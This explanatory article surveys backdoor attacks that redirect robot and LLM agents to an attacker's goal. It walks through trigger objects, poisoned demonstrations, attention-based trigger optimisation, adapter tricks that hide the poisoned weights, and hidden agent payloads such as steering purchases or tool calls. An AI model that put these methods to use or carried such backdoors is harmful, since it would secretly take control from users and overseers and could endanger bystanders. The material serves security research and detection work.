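# Backdoors that redirect instruction-following agents to an attacker's goal

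## How an agent gets its goal from an instruction, and how training can corrupt that link

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model to appear only when a particular cue is present. Researchers call the cue the trigger and the behaviour the payload. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, trace the idea to image-recognition work by Gu and colleagues, whose street-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a yellow square sticker.

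Unlike a classifier, which gives a single answer, an instruction-following agent takes a request in ordinary words and acts on it, often over many steps. For example, a robot arm clears a table, a shopping program searches a catalogue and buys something, or a coding assistant runs commands on a computer. An attacker can therefore aim to make the agent competently carry out a task its user never gave it, rather than just give a wrong answer. Whether an attacker can do this, and how reliably, depends on how the agent turns the words into a goal.

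### From the words to the goal

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. For a language-conditioned agent the rule has the form

π(a | o, ℓ)

which gives the probability of each action a, given what the agent observes (o) and the instruction (ℓ). Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, speak of a "language-conditional" problem when the words are part of the task itself, for instance because they specify the goal or the reward. They set this apart from problems where text merely helps an agent to learn. In the common deep-learning design, a network turns both the instruction and the observation into lists of numbers and computes the action from the two together. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a recent version of this for robots: camera images and a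 sentence go in, arm and gripper movements come out.

*TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection in robots, uses a simulated household task in which the robot has to put the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in a basket. The camera image alone does not determine what the robot should do, because if the user asked for only the sauce, the robot should leave the soup where it is. No single movement determines the goal either, since closing the gripper around the soup is a sensible first step towards either filling the basket or putting the soup in a cupboard. Only the instruction determines which outcome the whole sequence of movements serves. This makes backdoors harder to detect because, as *TMT* points out, a detector may have to distinguish harmless from triggered behaviour when both involve the same actions but differ in the goal they serve.

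The robot learns this dependence on ℓ from training data that pair instructions with recorded demonstrations. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its movements match the recorded ones. If the arm nearly always goes to the soup in demonstrations whose instructions mention soup, the model learns to move the arm there when an instruction contains that word. The link between instruction and movement comes from patterns in the data, not from a separate rule in the software, so data with different patterns can teach a different link.

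Agents built on large language models fit the same form, but their input includes a longer history. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write each step as a thought plus an action, whose probability depends on the user's query and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations. For such an agent, o stands for everything in its context so far, including web pages, tool outputs and its own notes.

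### What a backdoor changes

A backdoored agent behaves as though it contained two policies and a switch:

π̃(a | o, ℓ) = π∗(a | o, ℓ) when no trigger is present

π̃(a | o, ℓ) = π†(a | o, ℓ) when a trigger is present

Here π∗ is the normal policy, which follows the instruction, and π† is whatever policy the attacker has trained in. Both usually share one network and one set of weights, so the switch between them describes the agent's behaviour and is not a separate component that an engineer could find and remove. *BACKDOORL* (2021) treats a game-playing agent as a mixture of a policy that tries to win and a policy that tries to lose as fast as possible, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) writes the same pair as a two-case formula. (*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) instead uses π† for the whole backdoored policy, not only its triggered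 half.) *BehaviorGuard* (2026) separates instant triggers, such as a small patch of pixels, from sequential ones, such as a particular run of actions over several time steps.

An attack is a backdoor if it stores behaviour that a trigger sets off in the model's weights, whether during training or afterwards. Surveys tend to include the time of the attack in the definition. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), for example, describes attackers embedding the trigger during training, which is the usual case. In *FlipVLA* (2026), the attacker never touches the training process or its data, but flips selected bits in the finished model's stored parameters. The robot then fails whenever a certain object is in view.

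To see how data alone can put it there, go back to the basket. The attacker adds some demonstrations in which a trigger object stands on the table, the instruction is an ordinary one, and the robot does something else. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, express the attacker's aim as making one sum as small as possible:

(error on poisoned demonstrations) + λ × (error on clean demonstrations)

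with λ setting the weight of normal performance. A network can make both terms small by letting the trigger override the instruction when it appears and following the instruction otherwise. The two terms do compete, because the same weights have to serve both. In ordinary mixed training with a poisoning rate of 1% (the share of the training data that the attacker controls), Huang and colleagues found that the updates from clean and from poisoned examples pulled in conflicting directions about 68% of the time. Clean examples are the vast majority, so they usually win. A low poisoning rate therefore makes it hard to teach the agent a long alternative task.

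Not every object that upsets a robot is a trigger. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, deal with this by stating three conditions. Write R(π, E) for the reward that a policy π can expect in an environment E, and Ẽ for the same environment with the trigger in it. Then the attacker wants

|R(π∗, E) − R(π̃, E)| < ε₁

R(π∗, E) − R(π̃, Ẽ) as large as possible

|R(π∗, E) − R(π∗, Ẽ)| < ε₂

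where ε₁ and ε₂ are small. In words: the backdoored agent earns about as much as a normal one when the trigger is absent and far less when it is present, while a normally trained agent earns about the same either way. The last condition is easy to skip, and it matters. An object that blocks the camera will spoil the work of any robot, backdoored or not.

### Disruption, fixed actions and redirection

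The conditions above measure lost reward, but an agent can lose reward in very different ways. *TMT* shows three backdoored robots given the same instruction about the soup and the sauce. With a white patch in view, one robot moves away from the groceries and never finishes. This is task disruption, in which π† can be almost anything that leaves the instructed task undone. Another robot, whose trigger combines a red dot in the image with the word "carefully" in the instruction, approaches a grocery item correctly and then opens its gripper. This is a fixed-action payload, in which π† outputs one set action or command whatever the situation.

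The remaining robot has an object called the "toxic box" in view. It approaches the box, grasps it and carries it off, and leaves the soup and the sauce alone. This is goal redirection. As a rough formula,

π†(a | o, ℓ) ≈ π∗(a | o, ℓ†)

where ℓ† is an instruction that the user never gave. The robot acts as a normal robot would act on a different sentence. It still has to see where things stand and correct its reach accordingly.

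Only goal redirection fully corrupts the link from instruction to goal. Under task disruption, the agent need not be working towards any outcome. The robot that drops the soup was following its instruction until the gripper opened, and the drop serves no further aim. Under redirection, the agent can still turn a goal into suitable movements, but the user no longer controls which goal it pursues, so changing the instruction doesn't change the outcome. In a test on a physical arm in *TMT*, the robot is told to put a carrot in a pot while an eggplant, the trigger, is in the scene. It instead picks up a knife and moves it towards the middle of the workspace. Because such movements can look competent, a monitor that checks for fumbling or jerky motion would find little sign of the attack.

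A fixed action can be hard to distinguish from a redirected goal. *AttackVLA* (2025) introduces BackdoorVLA, a backdoor that replaces the robot's normal movements with a long sequence predefined by the attacker. This is a fixed-action payload if the arm only replays the sequence, but redirection if the arm adjusts when someone moves the target object. Huang and colleagues count an adapted version of BackdoorVLA as goal-directed. *AttackVLA* also argues that a backdoor can teach a model behaviour beyond its original abilities. In that case, there may be no sentence ℓ† that would have produced the behaviour in the clean model, and the formula above holds only as an analogy.

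The meaning of a reported success rate depends on these differences. Studies define the clean success rate in much the same way, as the share of trials without a trigger in which the agent completes the instructed task. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs, so its meaning changes with the payload. When the payload is task disruption, every failure counts as a success for the attacker, including failures that would have happened without the backdoor. Huang and colleagues put the trigger object in front of an unpoisoned robot model, OpenVLA, and it failed 56% of a set of long tasks. An attack that scores 96% on those tasks has therefore raised the failure rate by about 40 percentage points.

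A stricter measure of redirection is the target success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the robot completes the attacker's task. It can be much lower than the rate at which triggered robots fail the instructed task. Huang and colleagues retested GoBA, an earlier redirecting attack, at 1% poisoning on one set of tasks. Triggered robots failed the instructed task in 94.2% of trials but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. In most trials, therefore, the attack disrupted the robot without redirecting it to the attacker's goal.

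### Where the trigger can sit

For a robot, the trigger is often an object on the table or a word in the command. Software agents read much more text, and most of it does not come from the user. Yang and colleagues distinguish triggers in the user's request from triggers in an observation that arrives later. In the first case, their shopping agent, asked for sneakers, adds a brand name to its first search and looks only at that brand. In the second, the agent searches normally, but if the brand appears in the results, it buys that brand's shoes without weighing the alternatives. Either way the user still gets sneakers, so the agent will pass a check that covers only the type of product.

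Yang and colleagues also describe an attack on the agent's intermediate reasoning, a category defined by where the payload appears rather than where the trigger is. When asked for a translation, the agent always calls one particular translation tool but still returns a correct translation. Any harm comes from the tool, which might, for instance, record the text. Because success depends on what the attacker needs, they report both how often the agent uses only the attacker's tool and how often it uses that tool at least once, which is enough for eavesdropping.

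Triggers can also appear in the material an agent works with. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) places them in the agent's plans, in documents it retrieves from memory and in the outputs of its tools. The agent adds these items to its context at each step, so a trigger that enters once can keep influencing later steps. In agents built on a GPT model, the trigger persisted in about 44% of attacks on planning, 60% on tools and 78% on memory.

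The trigger an attacker chooses also determines who activates the backdoor. In older attacks on language models, the trigger was typically a secret that the attacker would use. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's trigger can be a common phrase, such as a request to buy sneakers, so that ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it and the attacker profits from each purchase.

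Backdoors differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent obeys them. An injection changes only what the agent reads, so it can work on a clean model and stops working when the text is removed. A backdoor changes the model's weights. Its trigger may be an ordinary object or phrase that contains no instruction and has no effect on a clean model, so filtering the input for suspicious commands will not find it. *StepTrigger* (2026) makes the same distinction between backdoors and jailbreaks, which also manipulate the input at the time of use. Not all papers follow this distinction. Feng and colleagues run six of their seven "backdoor" attacks on closed commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot change, by poisoning the agent's prompts, memory or tools. By the definition used here, their results on closed models are closer to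 prompt injection, and the persistence figures above describe how tainted text spreads through an agent, not how well a model retains a planted trigger.

### Who can tamper with training

To put a backdoor in an agent's weights, an attacker needs some influence over how those weights are produced. A modern agent is trained in several stages, and different people can tamper with each. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from enormous collections, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from worked examples of the job, such as records of completed tasks for a software agent or demonstrations for a robot, and anyone who records, collects or passes on those examples can corrupt them. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two outputs is better, and training favours the kind they prefer, so a dishonest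 rater or the builder of the scoring model can skew the result. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives rewards and shifts towards whatever brings more reward, so whoever runs the training or supplies the environment can interfere.

Anyone who hosts or redistributes the finished model can also tamper with it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it builds on. They also describe editing the weights directly, which takes fewer resources than retraining. In one example, Li and colleagues planted backdoors in two older text models using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and the payload often appeared in nearly every triggered test.

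An attacker's reach depends heavily on which of these positions they hold, and the poisoning rate does not capture the difference. The method of Huang and colleagues needs only 1% poisoned demonstrations, but their attacker also has full access to the model and controls the fine-tuning procedure, which handles clean and poisoned examples separately. A single contributor to a shared dataset might manage to poison 1% of it, but would have a harder job without that access and control.

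### From Atari to lava: a backdoor in miniature

*TrojDRL* describes its attack as the first training-time backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are neural networks. It trained agents on six Atari games and used a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. One version taught the agent to respond to the patch with a single chosen action. During training, that action earned +1 whenever the patch was on the screen, and any other action earned −1. A second version rewarded random actions. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, could be enough for the single-action version.

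Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. A dishonest training provider could alter the agent's observations, actions and rewards. Someone who had only tampered with the training environment could alter the observations and rewards, but not the agent's choice of action. The attack worked for both, but it only made the agent take a fixed action or disrupted its behavior, without giving it a new goal.

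A small grid world called LavaWorld comes closer to that. It is part of TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA to find ways to detect and remove backdoors. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom right. A line of orange "lava" squares with a single gap crosses the grid, and entering the lava ends the episode. The positions of the line and the gap change from one episode to the next. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it, and it can move forward, turn left or turn right.

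In the clean version, the reward for being in state s at step t, when an episode allows at most T steps, is

R(s) = 1 − 0.9 t/T if s is the green goal, and 0 otherwise.

The subtraction rewards speed. With T = 100, an agent that arrives at step 10 earns 0.91, and one that arrives at step 50 earns 0.55. In the poisoned version the agent sees the trigger, and lava takes the place of the goal:

R̄(s) = 1 − 0.9 t/T if s is lava, and 0 otherwise (including at the green goal).

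This follows the explanation that Ashcraft and colleagues and Reese and colleagues both give in words. Taken literally, the formula printed in both works instead gives no reward for lava and rewards the agent for reaching the goal late. The trained agents walk into the lava, so the explanation in words must be right.

The trigger is a change to the numbers that encode the agent's view. The agent sees each square as a few small integers, and the attacker either adds a constant to all of them or multiplies them all by a constant. Ashcraft and colleagues trained each agent in ten copies of the world at once, eight clean and two poisoned. The agent isn't told which copy it is in, so it can do well in all ten only by heading for the lava when the numbers are altered and for the goal otherwise.

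The agents learned both behaviours. In one of the two network designs, the backdoored agents reached the green goal in 99% of episodes without the trigger, about as often as agents trained only on clean data, and entered the lava in 98% of episodes with it. The other design scored 98% on both. Most of these agents were trained until they passed a threshold for both behaviours, and the analysis includes only models that learned the task. The figures therefore show how well one small network can combine the backdoor with the normal task, but they don't measure how often a first attempt succeeds. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* publicly released a set of LavaWorld agents, some of them poisoned, for people to test detectors on.

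An attacker would struggle to use this trigger in the field because it requires access to the signal between the agent's sensors and its network. Ashcraft and colleagues so built versions with triggers that can appear in the agent's environment. In Randomized LavaWorld, the lava squares are scattered, and five of them in the shape of a cross form the trigger. Once the agent has seen the cross, the altered reward applies until the end of the episode and is given only for stepping into one of those five squares. In another environment, a wheeled vehicle should drive to a green target and avoid a red obstacle while other objects move around. When those objects flank or follow the vehicle in a set pattern, it heads for the obstacle. In both cases the agent has to locate its target each time and steer towards it, so a fixed action would not be enough.

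However, none of these agents takes a verbal instruction. Their policy is π(a | o), without an instruction ℓ as input. The designers set the normal goal through the reward and the user cannot change it afterwards, so the attacker only had to replace one destination with another. A language-conditioned agent can have a different normal goal for each instruction it understands, and a redirecting trigger has to override whichever one the user gives.

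## Robots that switch tasks when they see a trigger object

To redirect a robot, an attacker has to make it complete a whole task, which means reaching for an object, grasping it, lifting it and putting it down, while correcting its movements along the way. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, got robot models to do this by adding recorded demonstrations to their training data. In most of them, the scene contains an extra object, and the arm picks it up instead of the object the user named. The written instruction is unchanged. They call the attack GoBA, for goal-oriented backdoor attack.

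Nearly all the experiments below run in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot manipulation tasks. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it for research on lifelong learning, in which a robot keeps learning new tasks. Security researchers mostly use its four ready-made suites, each with ten tasks and 50 demonstrations per task. LIBERO-Object asks the arm to put different groceries in a basket, LIBERO-Spatial varies where objects are placed, and LIBERO-Long has tasks with many steps. LIBERO-Goal changes the goal but keeps the objects and their layout the same. Only the instruction distinguishes its tasks from one another, so a trigger must override the instruction to make the robot switch tasks.

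### Poisoning the demonstrations and nothing else

To build the BadLIBERO dataset, human operators steered the simulated arm with a 3D mouse and recorded 12 poisoned demonstrations for each task. In the main experiment, the trigger was a box with a toxic-warning label, and the attacker's task was to pick up the box and put it on the right side of the work surface. The poisoning rate was 10%, or about five poisoned demonstrations alongside the 50 normal ones for each task. The training data therefore paired every instruction with its proper task and, when the box was in view, with the attacker's task.

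Earlier attacks on VLA models had mostly counted failed tasks. Zhou and colleagues instead sorted triggered runs into three levels:

- Level 1, "nothing to do": the arm touches no object and attempts neither task.
- Level 2, "try to do": the gripper touches the attacker's target object, but the arm fails to pick it up or to put it in the right place.
- Level 3, "success to do": the arm completes the attacker's task.

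Only level 3 matches the target success rate defined earlier. Runs where the robot goes after the object the user named don't count toward any of the three levels, so the shares may not add up to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues attacked two models, OpenVLA and π0. OpenVLA outputs each movement as a string of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. π0 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a smooth stretch of movement. With the box in view, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of runs on average and at least 95% in every suite, while OpenVLA completed it in 58.4%. Without the box, neither model's success rate fell more than 0.3 percentage points below normal in any suite.

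When triggered, OpenVLA nearly always went for the box but often failed to finish the attacker's task, so its lower score doesn't mean that it kept following the user. Levels 2 and 3 together cover between 93% and 98% of its triggered runs in each suite. General clumsiness only partly explains the failures, since on LIBERO-Object the backdoored OpenVLA completed 92.9% of its normal tasks but only 63.1% of the attacker's. It was trained on about ten times as many demonstrations with groceries as with the box, which may account for some of the difference.

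### Colour, size and what the robot has to do

Zhou and colleagues ran further tests to find out what makes a good trigger, using OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object with a packet of cookies as the trigger and the same 10% poisoning rate. They first varied the attacker's task. The arm succeeded in 62.3% of triggered runs when it had to put the cookies in a new place, and in 60.1% when it had to put them in the usual basket. When it had to put the grocery the user had named in the new place, it succeeded in only 49.3% of runs, and in nearly 30% it touched nothing.

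In that last task, the robot must follow half of the instruction and override the other half, which may be harder to learn than ignoring the named object altogether. The cookies also serve only as a signal, and the arm never handles them. In the other two tasks the robot must grasp the cookies as well, so a robot that has learned only to reach for them already performs the first step of the attacker's task.

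The packet's colour clearly affected the attacker's success. Plain white packaging raised it from 62.3% to 77.3%, random noise to 73.1% and plain black to 66.7%. Size made little difference, with success between 48% and 55% for packets ranging from a thousandth of the original volume (a tenth of the length) to more than three times it. The size tests used the task in which the arm moves the named grocery, so that small or bulky packets would not be harder to grasp.

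An attacker can choose almost any size of trigger object, but must then mostly use that size. Robots trained with a packet of one size generally ignored packets of other sizes, although the normal packet did trigger the backdoor in a robot trained on the largest one. Colour also mattered. The original and noise-patterned packets could replace each other, though somewhat less effectively, but the plain ones could not. *BEAT*, which plants object triggers in agents built on vision-language models, also notes that objects are hard to implant as triggers because their appearance varies with viewpoint and lighting.

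The object's shape mattered because the arm had to hold it. The operators who recorded the demonstrations found a knife the hardest object to grasp, and the backdoored robot also struggled to grasp it. In 59.0% of runs, the robot reached for the knife but failed to finish the task. It completed the task in 25.6%.

A test with several packets gives some evidence that the robot responds to the scene rather than just replaying a recorded movement. Adding a second packet well away from the first lowered the attacker's success from 62.3% to 55.0%, and adding a third close to the first lowered it to 27.2%. In some of these runs the arm swung back and forth between packets, and in others it grasped the right one and then stood still until time ran out. A replayed movement would have continued despite the extra packets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model misidentified the neighbouring packet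 as the target and so behaved as if the lift had not yet happened.

### Derailing a robot and redirecting it

A backdoor can reach near-perfect scores without giving the robot another task. *BadVLA* (2025) describes such an attack, in which the attacker controls the training. The first stage alters the part of the model that processes images, so that adding the trigger to an image greatly changes its internal features. A measure of similarity between the features with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The second stage freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. At run time, the trigger produces features that the rest of the model was never trained on, and the robot's movements drift off course until the grasp fails.

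No demonstration of an attacker's task enters this process, so the payload is task disruption. The success measure reflects that:

attack success = (1 − S₁/B₁) × (S₀/B₀), capped at 100%

Here S₁ and S₀ are the backdoored model's success rates on the user's task with and without the trigger, and B₁ and B₀ are the same rates for an unpoisoned model. In one LIBERO-Long test, the backdoored robot never succeeded with the trigger present and succeeded 95.0% of the time without it, compared with 96.7% for the unpoisoned model. The resulting attack success is 98.2%. The calculation does not include what the robot did when it failed. *BadVLA* leaves open whether targeted backdoors would work on VLA models.

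Several later attacks vary the trigger or hide the failure better, and they too are counted as successful when the robot fails its task. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger, which a maintenance technician could set. A robot trained on 10% poisoned data then fails more than 90% of the time on most of five real-world tasks. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) pushes the arm gently off course just before the grasp, during a movement that the model has already planned and won't correct using new observations. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers such as an upside-down cup to lock the arm in a set pose or shift its aim slightly, but it requires full access to the model and its training.

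Huang and colleagues compared disrupting and redirecting attacks under the same conditions, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The table gives their results in two suites for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts several movements at a time. Only the BackdoorVLA attack, from *AttackVLA*, changes the instruction, by adding a trigger phrase.

| Attack | LIBERO-Goal: user's task failed | LIBERO-Goal: attacker's task completed | LIBERO-Long: user's task failed | LIBERO-Long: attacker's task completed |
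|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 5.8% | 0% | 7.8% | 0% |
| *BadVLA* | 77.2% | has none | 68.2% | has none |
| GoBA | 94.2% | 35.6% | 43.4% | 4.8% |
| BackdoorVLA | 92.4% | 34.4% | 58.8% | 9.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | 96.2% | 79.4% | 93.6% | 68.2% |

On LIBERO-Goal, GoBA and the method of Huang and colleagues make the robot fail almost equally often, but the rates at which it completes the attacker's task differ by 44 percentage points.

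Target success can understate an attack's effect because it gives no credit for a half-finished task. Huang and colleagues broke triggered runs on LIBERO-Spatial into five stages: approaching the trigger object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it, and getting it to rest in the right place. Under every redirecting attack, the arm nearly always approached the trigger. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, the share of runs still on track fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting and releasing. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45 points between releasing and coming to rest. In many of these runs, the user had already lost control of the robot's goal, but the robot didn't finish the attacker's task. Whether that counts as redirection depends on the harm. An attacker who wants a knife put in a particular spot needs the last stage, but a bystander may be in danger as soon as the arm lifts the knife.

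### One poisoned demonstration in a hundred

Huang and colleagues designed their method to make robots complete the attacker's task with very few poisoned examples. They tested it on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its successor π0.5, in all four LIBERO suites. Across these 16 combinations, triggered robots completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of runs on average. BackdoorVLA, the strongest of the earlier attacks, reached 15.5%, and GoBA about 13%. Each model's average was between 75% and 80%, so OpenVLA's weakness under GoBA may be due more to the attack than to how the model generates movements.

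In most suites, the attacker's task was to pick up an added object and place it on a plate or in a basket. On LIBERO-Long, the robot had to move a bottle of tomato sauce to a set area of the table. Each suite had five poisoned demonstrations among about 500. Since a suite has ten tasks, at least half of the instructions never appeared with the trigger during training. The test runs covered all ten tasks equally, so an attack that worked only on instructions paired with the trigger in training would succeed in at most 50% of runs. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, the attack succeeded in 79.4%. The trigger must therefore have overridden some instructions it was never paired with, even though those instructions ask for different things in the same scene.

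The method has two stages. The model is unlikely to learn to connect a trigger with a long sequence of movements from only five examples, so the first stage looks for a trigger that is easier to connect with those movements. Updates from the clean examples also tend to cancel updates from the poisoned ones, so the second stage keeps the two sets of updates separate.

### Drawing the model from the named object to the trigger

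In the first stage, the attacker adjusts the trigger while keeping the robot model fixed. Software renders a three-dimensional object into the recorded camera images in a way that lets the attacker calculate how a small change in its surface, position or size would alter the model's response. The attacker then strengthens the trigger's effect through repeated small changes. Three terms guide the search. One measures how closely the model's movements match the attacker's demonstration, and the other two concern attention.

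When a model of this kind computes a movement, it combines information from many small patches of the image and from the words of the instruction. It gives each patch and word a weight, and these weights are its attention. For an object in the image, Huang and colleagues use

attention density = (total attention on the patches that show the object) ÷ (number of those patches)

The visual term favours triggers that raise the density on the trigger and lower it on the object the user named. Without the division, the search could raise the total just by making the trigger bigger.

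The language term lowers attention to the words that describe the named object, but it also penalises any change in attention to "pick" and "place". If the user's instruction ℓ is "pick up the bowl and place it on the plate", the attacker's instruction ℓ† keeps the verbs and replaces only the object's name. The model therefore still needs the skills that it associates with those verbs.

Huang and colleagues measured how much each term contributes, using OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. With the second stage and an unoptimised trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task in 20.4% of runs. Optimising the trigger on movements alone raised this to 51.4%, and adding the visual term raised it to 74.8%. The language term added seven points when combined with the movement term alone, and nearly twelve when the visual term was also present, which brought the rate to 86.4%. Turning the model away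 from the word "bowl" seems to help most when the model is already attending to something else in the image.

Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar shift without training for it. They mapped OpenVLA's attention for the word "soup" while a packet of cookies stood nearby. The backdoored model's attention moved to the cookies and stayed there even after the gripper dropped the packet, while the unpoisoned model's attention did not move to them. In a run where the backdoor failed, attention began on both objects and faded from the cookies as the arm moved towards the soup. These maps cover a handful of runs, and attention is an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behaviour. The experiment with the separate terms is better evidence because changing what the attacker optimised changed what the robot did.

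### Keeping clean and poisoned updates apart

In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues argue that a central reason traditional backdoor methods fail on vision-language-action models is that clean and poisoned updates conflict, which they call gradient interference. Huang and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by adding two small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to a frozen model. Both adapters affect every movement the robot makes, but clean demonstrations update only one and poisoned demonstrations update only the other. Hundreds of clean demonstrations therefore cannot directly overwrite what the model learned from five poisoned ones.

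The poisoned adapter is also active when no trigger is in view, so it could still disrupt normal behaviour. The procedure adjusts any poisoned update that would make the robot worse at its clean tasks, while still requiring some progress on the attacker's task. Finally, it rebalances the poisoned adapter and merges both adapters into the model's ordinary weights, so nobody can simply delete the poisoned one.

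With the optimised trigger but a single shared adapter, the robot completed the attacker's task in 68.8% of runs and its normal tasks in 89.2%. The full second stage raised these figures to 86.4% and 95.2%. Both stages help, but optimising the trigger increases the attacker's success rate much more. Without it, the full second stage reached only the 20.4% mentioned above.

### Why GoBA drops from 97% to 13%

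GoBA made π0 complete the attacker's task in 97.0% of runs in the original experiments, but in 13.3% when Huang and colleagues reran the attack. Most of the gap comes from the share of demonstrations that were poisoned. A 10% rate puts about 50 poisoned demonstrations in a suite, spread over all ten tasks, while a 1% rate puts in five.

Zhou and colleagues had themselves found the same weakness when they tested different poisoning rates. The attack succeeded 84.9% of the time at 10% poisoning, 66.5% at 2% and 22.9% at 1%. A rate of 2% is enough for one poisoned demonstration per task, but at 1% half of the tasks have none and could not be triggered. The 22.9% average over all tasks therefore means a success rate of roughly 46% on the other half. Xu and colleagues saw a similar drop, for the same reason, when they cut the poisoning rate of their drift attack to 1%.

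The rerun also used different trigger objects from the original and a strict definition of success, which required the object to rest in the right place for 12 consecutive time steps. For OpenVLA-OFT, Huang and colleagues began their own attack from a model already trained at length on clean data, while the earlier attacks started from OpenVLA's base weights. The rerun's GoBA model completed only 58.2% of its normal tasks on LIBERO-Long, compared with 94.5% for a published clean model, so it may have been poorly trained in general. The comparison on OpenVLA-OFT therefore probably makes the newer method look somewhat better than it is. But on π0, GoBA succeeded in 89.8% of clean runs and still had a low target success rate, so uneven training can't explain the whole difference.

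In the first of the two tests at 1%, Zhou and colleagues found that triggered robots still completed the user's task in 43% of runs. In the second, the rerun on π0, they did so in only 27%, even though the attacker also succeeded less often.

### What the attacker has to control

Zhou and colleagues assume that GoBA's attacker can add demonstrations to a training dataset but knows nothing about the model and has no control over its training. That could be anyone who publishes a dataset online or helps collect one. GoBA's poisoned examples show a sensible task, which also helps the attack. In *BadVLA*'s test of ordinary data poisoning with random movements as the payload, the robots could not complete any task, even without the trigger.

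Besides bad data, the attacker in Huang and colleagues' study needs access to the model and control of its fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for others or someone who releases a tampered model for download could have both. The 78.2% result therefore doesn't show that 1% of bad data alone is enough to redirect a robot. GoBA's results at 1% are more relevant to an attacker who controls only the data, and they are much lower.

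An attacker could also optimise a trigger on a public copy of a model and then contribute only training data. Huang and colleagues did not test this case. Their 68.8% result with a single shared adapter suggests that a well-chosen trigger might account for much of the attack's success, but the attacker still ran the training in that experiment. Zhou and colleagues found that plain white packaging works better than the original, so the choice of object also matters for an attacker who never sees the model.

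In every case, someone also has to put the trigger in front of the robot. If the trigger is an ordinary household object, an unsuspecting user could do this.

### Trials on a real arm

Huang and colleagues also tried their method on a physical robot, a six-jointed arm with a camera, controlled by one backdoored π0.5 model. They gave it four tasks, such as putting a blue bowl on a white plate or a yellow cup in a tray, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each task. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. The attacker's task was to place that cup on a white plate without grasping any object in the user's task.

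Each task had 20 trials with the cup and 20 without. With the cup present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed the user's task in 72 (90%). Allowing only for chance, 46 successes in 80 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 47% to 68% for completing the attacker's task. Individual tasks ranged from 8 to 14 successes, but 20 trials each is too few to rank them.

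The 90% needs the same caution as failure rates in simulation, because this arm often failed even without the trigger. The backdoored robot completed its normal tasks in 48 of 80 trials without the cup, and an unpoisoned model did little better with 50. The attacker's 46 successes look rather high by comparison, because they mean the robot was about as reliable at the attacker's task as at the user's. On the longest task, moving a toy apple in two steps, the backdoored robot succeeded in 6 of 20 trials without the cup, but it completed the attacker's simpler task in 14 of 20 with the cup on the table.

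## Trigger words in a robot's command or plan

An attacker can also put the trigger in the command itself, so nobody has to place an object in front of the robot. The attacker or an unsuspecting user still has to say or type the trigger word.

The effect of a trigger word depends on how the robot processes the command. In a vision-language-action model, the words go straight into the network that moves the arm. In other robots, a language model first turns the command into a written plan, and separate software carries out the steps.

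### Three poisoned episodes in a shared dataset

Hobbyists and laboratories share recorded robot demonstrations through LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested how few bad recordings in such data could create a backdoor. They fine-tuned smolVLA, a small VLA model for cheap hardware, to make a low-cost arm pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They recorded 400 demonstrations and used 320 for training and 80 for testing.

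To make a poisoned episode, Bühler and Schutera took a clean one, put an invented word in front of the command, replaced every recorded action with the same joint position, and froze the camera images at the first frame. An attacker can do this by editing existing data, without a robot. They trained three models, each on 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones.

| Poisoned episodes added | Task success without the trigger word | Task success with the trigger word |
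|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Each model was tested in 30 trials without the trigger word and 90 with it. The word was always at the front of the command in training, but in the tests it appeared at the front, in the middle or at the end. With three poisoned episodes in the training data, the robot failed every trial that included the word, wherever it appeared in the command.

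This is a fixed-action payload because the trained response is one set of joint angles, wherever the brick lies, with no other task to complete. Bühler and Schutera compared the models' predicted joint angles with the correct ones from the test recordings, on a scale where 1 is the closest match in the study and 0 the furthest. With three poisoned episodes, the trigger word lowered the score from about 0.94 to 0.17, which is consistent with the arm going to the attacker's position and staying there. With one poisoned episode, the score stayed at 0.94. The arm still moved in roughly the right way but usually failed to place the brick, so the result was task disruption.

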